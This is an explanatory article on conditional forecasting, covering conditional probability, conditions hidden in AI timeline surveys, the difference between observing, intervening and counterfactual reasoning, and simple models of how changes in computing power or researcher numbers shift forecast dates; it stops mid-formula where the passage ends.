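# Conditional forecasting: how a forecast changes when one assumption changes

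## What is a conditional forecast?

A conditional forecast is a probability, or a probability distribution, for an outcome given that some stated condition holds. "If the central bank raises interest rates next month, the chance of a recession within a year is 30%" is a conditional forecast. Economists, energy analysts and climate scientists make them routinely, often because the outcome depends on a decision that nobody has taken yet. Forecasters of artificial intelligence also estimate how soon machines would do every job as well as people if computing power were ten times as plentiful as expected, or if governments stepped in to slow development.

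The condition in a conditional forecast is an assumption that the forecaster accepts for the sake of the question, however unlikely she thinks it is. An unconditional forecast averages over every way the world might go, including those with wars, booms and new laws, weighted by probability. Several well-known forecasts of AI progress are conditional, but people repeat their dates without the condition.

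### The probability of A given B

Call the outcome A and the condition B. The conditional probability P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", has this definition:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero.

Suppose a forecaster writes down 100 equally likely futures. B happens in 30 of them, and A happens in 21 of those 30. To find P(A|B), she ignores the 70 futures without B and divides 21 by 30, which gives 0.7. P(A and B), the chance that both happen, is 21 out of 100, or 0.21. Someone who hears "70% if B" but remembers only "70%" is wrongly applying the forecast to the 70 futures without B as well.

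Those futures come back in when she wants the unconditional probability. A can happen in exactly two ways, with B or without it, and the two never overlap, so their probabilities add:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Rearranging the definition above gives P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B), and likewise for "not B". Putting these in yields the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B).

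If A happens in 28 of the 70 futures without B, then P(A|not B) is 0.4, and P(A) = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49.

An unconditional probability therefore always lies between the two conditional ones, closer to the one whose condition is more likely. A forecaster who gives conditional probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 but an overall probability of 0.8 for A has contradicted herself. An unlikely condition can also change the forecast a lot if it comes true, yet contribute little to the overall forecast beforehand. In this example, learning that B is true would raise the forecast by 21 points, while learning that it is false would lower it by only 9.

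The law works for any number of scenarios, as long as exactly one of them must happen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where "rapid" means that AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists on their panel gave these average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, respectively. Their median forecast for annual growth in US output in the late 2040s was 2.5% unconditionally (the team calls this "all-things-considered") and 3.5% given rapid progress. The two figures are consistent. If we treat these medians as averages, which is only roughly right, growth outside the rapid scenario would be about 2.3%, and the 14% chance of rapid progress raises the overall forecast by about 0.2 percentage points. The team checked each participant's answers for this kind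 of consistency and let those whose conditional and unconditional forecasts clashed revise them.

### Timelines, drivers and baselines

A forecast of when a milestone will arrive is a distribution over dates, which forecasters call a timeline. It is usually drawn as a rising curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. A quantile is the year at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. The median is the 50% quantile, and the quartiles are the 25% and 75% quantiles. One can read the curve from probability to year or from year to probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, and gave the other half three years and asked for probabilities.

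In most AI timelines, the median is later than the mode, the single most likely year, because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes how several newspapers confused the two early in 2026. They compared the modal year from the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group's forecasts had changed, but by less than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

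A median leaves out most of the forecast, even when everyone reads it correctly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recommends quoting at least two points on the cumulative probability curve, such as the years when it reaches 20% and 80%.

A conditional timeline is the same kind of curve, drawn on the assumption that a given condition holds. The condition often concerns a driver, meaning an input thought to affect the outcome, such as computing power, funding or research labour. The forecaster first draws a baseline curve with the driver on its expected path, then a second curve with the driver changed. If the median is 2040 on the baseline and 2036 with ten times the computing power, the change moves the median four years earlier, though the shift may differ elsewhere on the curve.

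Strictly speaking, a baseline is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes one path for the driver, while an unconditional forecast averages over all possible paths. The two can therefore differ. For example, if a collapse in funding would delay a milestone by twenty years and a boom would advance it by only three, the unconditional forecast will be later than the baseline even if booms and collapses are equally likely.

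The law of total probability applies to the height of the curve at each year but not to medians, so averaging two conditional medians does not generally give the unconditional median.

### Three conditions that are easy to miss

The year 2047, often cited in writing about AI, comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. But they told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A world war or a collapse of the chip supply would presumably count as such a disruption, so the forecast applies only if nothing like that happens.

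A companion question, which 774 respondents answered, was about when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. It had no such instruction, and the 50% year was 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, since the two milestones are nearly the same thing, and they list the missing instruction as one possible cause. (Another is that these respondents had just worked through four specific occupations, surgeon and truck driver among them.)

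In figures that Adamczewski tabulates, the occupations curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the tasks curve, which assumes no major disruption of science, has already passed 50%. Suppose one forecaster gave both probabilities for a single event. By the law of total probability, her chance of no disruption multiplied by at least 0.5 could not exceed 0.2. She would have to put the chance of no disruption at 40% or less, and the chance of a major disruption at 60% or more. The typical AI researcher seems unlikely to believe that, so the instruction to assume no disruption probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the curves.

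The survey paper's abstract states the condition as "if science continues undisrupted", but later writing tends to omit it. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey. Seven reported either result, and six of those gave only the tasks figure, which is the conditional one. Karger and colleagues, who are careful about conditions in their own survey, cite 2047 without the condition. Adamczewski mentions the condition in a footnote but pools the two sets of answers into one curve, so its median of 2073 mixes a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

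The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of high accuracy) and members of the public. Its median expert expects AGI by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That date depends on a different sort of condition, the panel's demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

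Panelists in the survey first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year, assuming this happens, and the quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 come from this second step. The law of total probability is easy to apply here. In the remaining 20% of futures the chance of AGI by 2050 is zero, so multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the unconditional one.

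| By the year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, around 2057 by straight-line interpolation. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but a shift of about seven years is too large to ignore. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

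The nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast has a condition in brackets: "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

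The same post calls for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development, which would make the forecast's condition false. The forecast doesn't cover what would happen in that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, notes that collective action of this kind would make the timelines longer. As an invented example, if the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. Accounting for a possible slowdown therefore changes the 2027 forecast from likely to slightly unlikely.

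In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. The group said that from then on its forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates from before and after August may therefore be forecasts of two different things.

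One figure in the November update has a further condition, that AI had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The authors inferred that rate from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They took a computer model that simulates many possible futures and kept only the runs that met the condition, which is the exercise with the 100 futures done by software. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the authors' model-based forecasts had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, so the February date rests on futures to which the model had given a low probability.

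### Why people ask for them

Conditional forecasts are often more useful than unconditional ones, even though the condition is easily lost. A government planning for a disaster wants to know what the disaster would be like, whether or not it is probable. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel then answered further questions assuming that such an event occurs. Unconditional answers would also have reflected the 38% chance that there would be no such event to plan for.

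Conditional forecasts also let people compare policies. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate how six policy proposals would affect economic output and labour force participation, both unconditionally and assuming rapid AI progress. The best response to AI may well depend on how fast it advances, and unconditional estimates would mostly reflect the slow and moderate scenarios. The team also wanted to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about how that would affect the economy.

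Conditional forecasts can also show the reasoning behind a number. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who gives some event U a 10% chance without much thought. The expert then estimates how likely a related event O is, how likely U would be if O happened, and how likely U would be if it didn't. Combining these estimates gives 13%. (For example, estimates of 20%, 45% and 5% would give 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13.) The three-point increase matters less than the breakdown, which lets a second expert see which of the three estimates she disputes. Molly treats the mismatch with the original 10% as a sign that O was worth thinking about.

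Asking about many such events shows which of them matter most. An event is worth investigating if the forecaster is unsure whether it will happen and would change her forecast a good deal if she found out. The same approach works for the drivers of progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if one input, such as funding or researcher effort, had been halved.

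The difference between two conditional forecasts may not be caused by the condition alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. AI may not account for all of the 1.15 million fewer deaths, because a world with rapid AI progress may also be richer or more peaceful for other reasons. The forecast for rapid progress may therefore differ from what experts would expect if someone sped up AI progress.

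## Is learning that a driver rose the same as making it rise?

Someone who asks "what if computing power were ten times greater?" may want any of three forecasts, and the same forecaster could give a different number for each.

- The indicative question is what to expect on learning that computing power has in fact risen tenfold.
- The interventional question is what would follow if somebody raised it tenfold from outside.
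- The counterfactual question, in the narrow sense used for causal models, is what would have happened by now if it had been ten times greater in the past.

Read literally, the survey question about deaths from infectious disease under rapid AI progress is indicative.

### Adding a condition to one's beliefs

The conditional probability P(A|B) answers the indicative question. Philosophers trace the idea to a footnote in Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. Ramsey imagines two people arguing about "If p, will q?" when both are in doubt about p. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis, which he describes as "fixing their degrees of belief in q given p". Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test.

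A forecaster who applies the test to computing power supposes she has learned that it rose tenfold and updates her other beliefs. She will probably think it more likely that investors were keen, that chip factories ran smoothly and that no war cut off supplies, and she includes these changes in her forecast.

The test doesn't require any connection between condition and outcome. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, considers a true-or-false survey item stating that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks the United States will use them whatever China does should answer "true". Likewise, P(A|B) can be high even if B has no effect on A.

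The test cannot be applied when the forecaster is certain the condition is false, because P(B) is then zero and P(A|B) is undefined. Ramsey thought of a conditional degree of belief as a bet that is off if the condition fails. He wrote that for someone sure the condition is false, the only question left is what follows from certain laws and hypotheses. Most later writers took the footnote to cover only indicative conditionals, but Sisti argues in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* that this remark contains a brief account of counterfactuals.

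Sisti supports the argument with another of Ramsey's notes, about whether a man would have gone for a walk if there had been no meeting. If we hold fixed that the secretary is careful, the man would not have received a notice, so he would have gone. If we hold fixed that he received a notice, he would have stayed. Ramsey accepts both conclusions, each relative to the facts held fixed.

### Choosing the nearest world

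Stalnaker extends the Ramsey test to conditions that the forecaster believes to be false. The forecaster adds the condition to her beliefs, adjusts the others as needed to avoid contradiction, and then considers whether the outcome follows. Stalnaker then replaces her beliefs with a possible world to explain what makes a conditional true. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in a world where A is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

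There may be several candidates for that world. Stalnaker says that context, purpose and the speaker's beliefs determine which one is meant, and he calls this "pragmatic ambiguity". In everyday cases, this ambiguity does little harm. Someone who wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday imagines the same history up to yesterday and the same boss with the same habits. He can even gather evidence about how the conversation would have gone, for example by asking the secretary what mood the boss was in. Similarly, what AI laboratories did when they received more chips is evidence about what they would have done with even more.

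However, adding a detail to the condition can reverse the answer. A match would light if it were struck, but not if it had soaked in water overnight first. A forecaster may believe that ten times as much computing power would bring a milestone forward, but not if an army had taken the extra chips for its own use.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a ranking of worlds to settle the choice. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he imagines that President Nixon had pressed a button that launches a nuclear attack. In the nearest world where Nixon presses it, history is exactly the same as ours until shortly before he does. Then a "tiny miracle" happens, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and after that events follow the ordinary laws of nature to a nuclear war.

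Lewis ranks a world where a second tiny miracle stops the signal in the wire as further away, even though it would be much more like ours. His ranking gives most weight to avoiding large and widespread breaches of natural law, then to matching as much of our history as possible perfectly, then to avoiding even small breaches. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. So the nearest world with more computing power is not one where the extra chips sit unused and everything carries on as before.

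Philosophers dispute whether this ranking keeps the past fixed while the future varies, as Lewis wanted. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that it fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. *Counterfactuals and the fixity of the past* (2014) objects that Lewis's theory needs too many exceptions. A forecaster can avoid both objections by stipulating that the past stays as it was.

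### Setting a driver from outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned that stipulation into a mathematical operation. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, written in 1994, Pearl (2013) compares two people who report that a barometer stands at x. One has read the barometer, and the other has forced it to x. Ordinary conditional probability treats the two reports alike because both add the same fact about the barometer, but only the reading is evidence about whether a storm is approaching. Pearl therefore writes P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone deliberately holds X at the value x.

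Computing the effect of do(X = x) requires a causal model, in which an equation for each variable states how its direct causes and a random disturbance determine it. The modeller replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and leaves the others alone. The change then affects the variables that X influences, directly or indirectly, but not X's causes. To condition on X = x instead, the modeller keeps all the equations and discards the futures in which X has any other value.

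### A worked example of confounding

Suppose the outcome A is that a milestone arrives by a certain date, the driver is computing power, and a hidden factor H is that investors believe AI is near. These probabilities are invented:

| | With H | Without H |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this state | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that computing power rises tenfold | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone if it does | 60% | 30% |
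| Chance of the milestone if it does not | 50% | 20% |

Raising computing power tenfold adds 10 percentage points to the chance of the milestone, whatever investors believe. Learning whether it rose makes a larger difference to the forecast. Out of 1,000 possible futures, investors are believers in 500, and computing power rises tenfold in 300 of those. It also rises tenfold in 50 of the other 500. The milestone arrives in 195 of these 350 tenfold futures (180 with believers and 15 without), so P(A|tenfold) is about 56%. It arrives in 190 of the remaining 650 (100 with believers and 90 without), so P(A|not tenfold) is about 29%. The gap is about 26 points, more than two and a half times the effect of raising computing power.

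The rest of the gap arises because the rise is evidence about investors. If the forecaster learns that the driver rose, she should increase her probability for H from 50% to 86% (300 out of 350). If she learns that it didn't, she should reduce it to 31% (200 out of 650). H by itself raises the probability of the milestone by 30 percentage points, and 30 points times the difference between 86% and 31% is about 16 points. A factor that influences both the driver and the outcome, as H does here, is called a confounder.

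Now suppose that somebody raises computing power tenfold in all 1,000 futures. Investors are still believers in only half of them. The milestone arrives in 300 + 150 = 450 futures, or 45%. If somebody instead prevents the rise everywhere, it arrives in 250 + 100 = 350, or 35%. In symbols, with T for tenfold computing power and h for the two possible states of the hidden factor:

P(A|T) = Σ P(A|T, h) × P(h|T)

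P(A|do(T)) = Σ P(A|T, h) × P(h)

The formulas differ only in the weights on h. Even if computing power had no effect on the milestone, learning that it had risen would still change the forecast through H. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for this kind of case, where a hidden common cause is the only link between two variables. Conditioning on one variable changes the distribution of the common cause and therefore of the other variable, while intervening on it changes neither.

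Pearl shows that learning that a driver rose and making it rise have the same effect on the forecast when the driver's causes are unrelated to the outcome once the driver's value is known. The effect is also the same if the forecaster already knows the state of those causes. In the example, someone who knows that investors are believers should forecast 60% if computing power rises tenfold, whatever caused the rise.

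Nobody can tell from the pair 56% and 29% how much of the gap is causal. A forecaster who had never thought of H, and believed that computing power itself was worth 26 points, could report the same two numbers. In his later overview of the field, Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the general point that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, because every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption. (Prices in conditional prediction markets have the same limitation.)

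### Looking back from a known outcome

Neither calculation so far is enough to answer the counterfactual question, because the forecaster already knows something about what happened. Suppose the date has passed, computing power did not rise tenfold and the milestone did not arrive. How likely is it that the milestone would have arrived with ten times the computing power?

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) sets out Pearl's procedure in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means using what happened to revise one's beliefs about the background. The facts fit 460 of the 1,000 futures, 100 with believing investors and 360 without, so the probability of H falls to about 22%. Action means setting computing power to tenfold in those 460 futures and leaving the rest of the background as it was. Prediction means working out what follows.

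The table doesn't contain enough information for the last step, because it gives chances for groups of futures, not how any single future would respond. If we make the natural assumption that extra computing power never prevents a milestone that would otherwise have arrived, the 10-point effect means that it would have turned failure into success in 20 of the 200 futures with believing investors but no rise, and in 45 of the 450 with neither believing investors nor a rise. That is 65 of the 460, or about 14%.

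The answers to the three questions are therefore 56%, 45% and 14%. The last is so low because the milestone didn't arrive, which is evidence of obstacles that the table doesn't list, and the calculation assumes that those obstacles also exist in the imagined past. A forecaster who carried over only what she had learned about investors, and drew the other obstacles afresh, would get 37%.

### Backtracking

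When people imagine a change, they sometimes imagine a different past too. Lewis borrows an example about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

This second line of reasoning is called backtracking. The reasoner asks how the supposed change could have come about and alters earlier events to allow for it. Lewis thinks this is legitimate in some conversations, but that people soon return to the standard reading, in which the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. He also notes that the phrase "would have to have been" is a typical sign of backtracking.

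In the investor example, a backtracker is asked what would follow if somebody raised computing power tenfold. She reasons that nobody would have bought so many chips without believing that AI was near, so she raises the probability of H. If she raises it as much as she would on learning that computing power had risen tenfold, she answers 56%, while the interventional answer is 45%.

She may also stop part of the way, since there is usually more than one way to explain a change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with a model in which X and a disturbance add up to Y, and then X, Y and another disturbance add up to Z. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? On the interventional reading X stays at 1 and Z is 3. A backtracker can attribute the change in Y to its disturbance, which also makes Z equal to 3, or to X, which makes it 4, or half to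 each, which makes it 3.5. The laws of the model permit infinitely many such explanations, so she needs a further rule for choosing among them. (X could stand for investors' enthusiasm, Y for computing power and Z for progress in AI.)

Psychologists have tested which reading people adopt. In a standard scenario, a commander, Anne, signals two marksmen, Bob and Chuck, to fire. Both shoot, and the prisoner Dan dies, though either shot alone would have killed him. The question is whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot. If Bob alone held his fire, Chuck's shot would still have killed Dan, but if Bob didn't shoot because Anne gave no signal, Chuck wouldn't have shot either and Dan would have lived.

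In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado describe two earlier experiments with this structure that gave nearly opposite results. In one, by Sloman and Lagnado, 80% of participants said that the final effect would still have happened, and 79% said the same of the initial cause, so most did not backtrack. In the other, by Rips and Edwards, almost everyone did. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the final effect first, while Rips and Edwards's participants had mostly started with the cause. Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that this difference in order was responsible, so they asked 320 people online the questions in one order or the other. Participants asked about the cause first backtracked more, while most of those asked about the effect first did not backtrack.

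Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, later fitted several models to these answers. In the best one, people can backtrack and then treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined world. Its average error on answers not used in the fitting was 64.6, compared with 72.2 for a model with the same memory but no backtracking and 83.2 for random guessing.

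The participants were reasoning about simple four-part devices, so the effect may be larger or smaller among experts forecasting AI. Still, an expert who has just explained where ten times as many chips might come from has imagined a world with different investors or governments, and she may well keep that world in mind when she forecasts a date.

### Does a hundredfold change have a nearest world?

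Lewis's ranking works well for a button, because a tiny change in one person's brain is enough to make them press it. A modest increase in computing power is not much harder to handle, since it only takes one chip company approving one more factory. A hundredfold increase is much harder, because it requires factories, power stations and years of construction.

Lewis discusses a small version of the problem. A match lies still, a foot from the striking surface, right up to the moment when we imagine it being struck. It can't travel a foot instantly, so the imagined history has to diverge from the actual one a little earlier. Lewis calls the time between the divergence and the strike the transition period, and he grants that there may be many ways for it to go, with no fact about which of them would have happened.

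The transition takes a moment for a match and hardly affects the outcome, but it could take years for a hundredfold change in computing power. If computing power normally trebled every year, a hundredfold lead would equal a little over four years of growth. The imagined history might diverge from ours when a government starts a crash programme, engineers find a much cheaper way to make chips, or investors become convinced of AI's promise several years early. Each of these worlds also differs from ours in something besides computing power that would affect the milestone. A crash programme might bring secrecy, and early enthusiasm would probably attract more researchers. The ranking gives no obvious reason to prefer one of these worlds to the others, so a hundredfold change doesn't seem to have a clear nearest world. Two experts who agree completely about how chips affect AI could therefore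 give very different dates.

One way to remove the ambiguity about causes is to stipulate a magic change. Overnight, every data centre has a hundred times as many working chips, with the electricity to run them, and everything else is as it was the day before. This is Pearl's do-operator in plain language. The question has to state the change explicitly, because on Lewis's ranking, chips appearing all over the world at once would be a large and widespread miracle, and a respondent left to choose her own nearest world would pick a slower and more ordinary history.

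No one could bring about a magic change like this, so the answer is not a forecast of any policy or of any future that might actually occur. The do-operator also assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact, which becomes harder to believe as the change grows. Nobody has seen how researchers, chip prices or the supply of training data would respond to a hundredfold jump in one night. The stipulation fixes the past, but the forecaster must still judge whether researchers would flock to the idle chips in the following year. Even so, a magic change is the better choice for someone who wants to measure how much computing power matters, because the realistic alternatives mix in the effects of whatever produced the increase.

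### Planners, policymakers and modellers

The indicative reading suits planners because they prepare for conditions they can't control. If the operator of an electricity grid sees computing power rise tenfold, he should use the 56%, because the rise is evidence about what investors believe, and their beliefs affect what happens next. But he will usually learn more than the fact that computing power rose. If the chips turn out to come from a state programme that had nothing to do with investors' beliefs, his probability for H should stay at 50% and his forecast should be 45%.

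A policymaker deciding whether to subsidise or restrict computing power should compare 45% with 35%. Using the 26-point gap would greatly overstate the effect of either policy. She should, however, count every effect of the policy, including effects on investors. If a subsidy that raised computing power tenfold also raised the chance that investors believe in AI from 50% to 70%, the probability of the milestone would be 51%. For outsiders, the subsidy is evidence about AI as well as a cause of progress if governments tend to fund chips when their officials have good reasons to think that AI is near.

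A modeller who changes one input and reruns her equations is performing an intervention, but the result reflects the input's real effect only as well as her equations capture cause and effect. For example, funding and the number of researchers may also have grown quickly in years when computing power did. If she fits a coefficient for computing power to such data without accounting for this, it will be confounded in the same way as the gap between 56% and 29%.

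Explaining past progress calls for the counterfactual reading. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade if one input had been halved. Anyone answering knows how the decade went and has to decide how much of that knowledge to carry over. That choice accounted for the difference between 14% and 37% in the example.

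## What must a question about a tenfold change specify?

A magic change settles where the extra computing power comes from, but "ten times the computing power" is still ambiguous, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. Suppose progress depended only on computing power, which normally grew tenfold a year. Having half as much computing power would delay a milestone ten years away by about four months, but the delay would be ten years if computing power grew half as fast.

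### A jump in level or a change in growth

Those two figures come from a simple model in which a milestone arrives once effective compute reaches a fixed amount. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures that efficiency by how much training compute developers need to reach a given capability. If better algorithms and data let developers reach it with a third of the compute, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

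Let D be the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and let effective compute grow by g orders of magnitude a year. The milestone is then D/g years away. Now suppose effective compute jumps k-fold once and afterwards grows at the old rate from its new, higher level. The distance left falls by log10(k), so

years saved = D/g − (D − log10(k))/g = log10(k)/g.

The time saved does not depend on D. With g = 1, a tenfold jump saves one year and a hundredfold jump saves two, whether the milestone was five years away or fifty, though neither can save more than the time remaining. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same conversion. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a software gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude counts as 6 to 16 years of progress.

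If the growth rate falls from g to h instead, the delay is D/h − D/g, which is proportional to the distance D. Halving g from 1 to 0.5 delays a milestone two years away by two years and one ten years away by ten years. The question must also define "half as fast", because half of tenfold a year could mean half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) or fivefold. Fivefold growth would delay the milestone ten years away by only about four years, rather than ten.

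A value of 1 for g is probably too low for recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that software adds another tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Adding the two gives a g of about 1.7, with a range of 1.0 to 2.4 from the software interval. A tenfold jump would then save about seven months, with a range of five months to a year.

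Growth may not continue at that rate. In the December 2025 version of its timelines model, the AI Futures Project lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy among the factors that could soon slow it. The formula should use the growth rate shortly before the milestone, because a tenfold jump lets developers skip the last order of magnitude of growth. If effective compute is growing by only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year by then, the jump saves four years.

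Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a realistic slowdown in the growth of computing power would affect METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI's spending projections implied that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, this slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. It delays the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

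### When the driver sets the pace

Hiring more researchers makes software improve faster but doesn't raise effective compute at once, so its effect on a forecast is calculated differently. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power e. Multiplying the number of researchers by k then multiplies the pace by k^e and divides the time remaining by k^e. With e = 0.3, ten times as many researchers would make progress about 2 times as fast, and a hundred times as many would make it about 4 times as fast. A milestone twenty years away would arrive in about ten years or five, and one four years away would arrive in about two years or one. Unlike a jump in effective compute, the change saves more time the further away the milestone is.

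The exponent e is an elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the percentage change in an output for a 1% change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. In a power law, the elasticity is constant and equals the exponent, so if e = 0.3, 1% more input always adds about 0.3% to the pace. One reason to expect e to be below 1 is that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains this effect, which economists call stepping on toes.

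A survey writer can recover e from a single answer:

e = log(new pace / old pace) / log(new input / old input).

If an expert thinks that half the researchers would have made 80% of the progress, her exponent e is log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 0.32. If she thinks that ten times the researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast, e is log(1.5)/log(10), or 0.18. An expert who gives both answers believes that returns diminish faster than they would under a power law, so no single exponent fits them.

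Extrapolating from a halving to a hundredfold increase is risky even if the power law holds. An expert who said 85% instead of 80% would have an e of 0.23. That five-point difference, hardly more than rounding, lowers the predicted pace after a hundredfold increase from 4.4 times the original to 2.9 times.

Both calculations can apply to computing power, because developers use it for large training runs and for experiments that improve their software. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A question about "ten times the compute" should therefore state which of these uses it covers.

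### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The pace calculation overstates the speedup for distant milestones if the driver was going to grow anyway. Cunningham and colleagues assume, roughly, that research input triples every year, so the baseline would reach ten times today's input in 2.1 years. If research input is all that drives progress, having that input now can put the field at most 2.1 years ahead, yet the pace calculation cut twenty years to ten.

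The pace would not stay doubled. In the standard economic model of research, which Cunningham and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues both use, improvements become harder to find as software gets better, and growing input offsets this. A sudden jump in input raises the pace at first, but researchers then use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace drifts back towards its old path. After a k-fold jump, progress ends up ahead by a fixed number of years, equal to log10(k) divided by the driver's own growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. The pace calculation is safer for near milestones, or for drivers that would otherwise have stayed flat.

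The fixed-requirement calculation fails when a milestone needs something that computing power can't supply, such as a clinical trial or an idea nobody has had. Once the compute requirement is met, extra chips save no time. But they can also make a difference of far more than a year. If a lack of money were going to stall compute growth at about a third of the requirement, a tenfold jump would determine whether the milestone was reached at all.

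It also assumes that a software improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an experiment in which the factor grew with scale. Researchers compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Thirty times the computing power therefore gave about 124 times the effective compute, measured by what an LSTM would need to match the Transformer. These training runs were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier.

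Bottlenecks work in the other direction. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula for inputs that partly depend on each other:

Y = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

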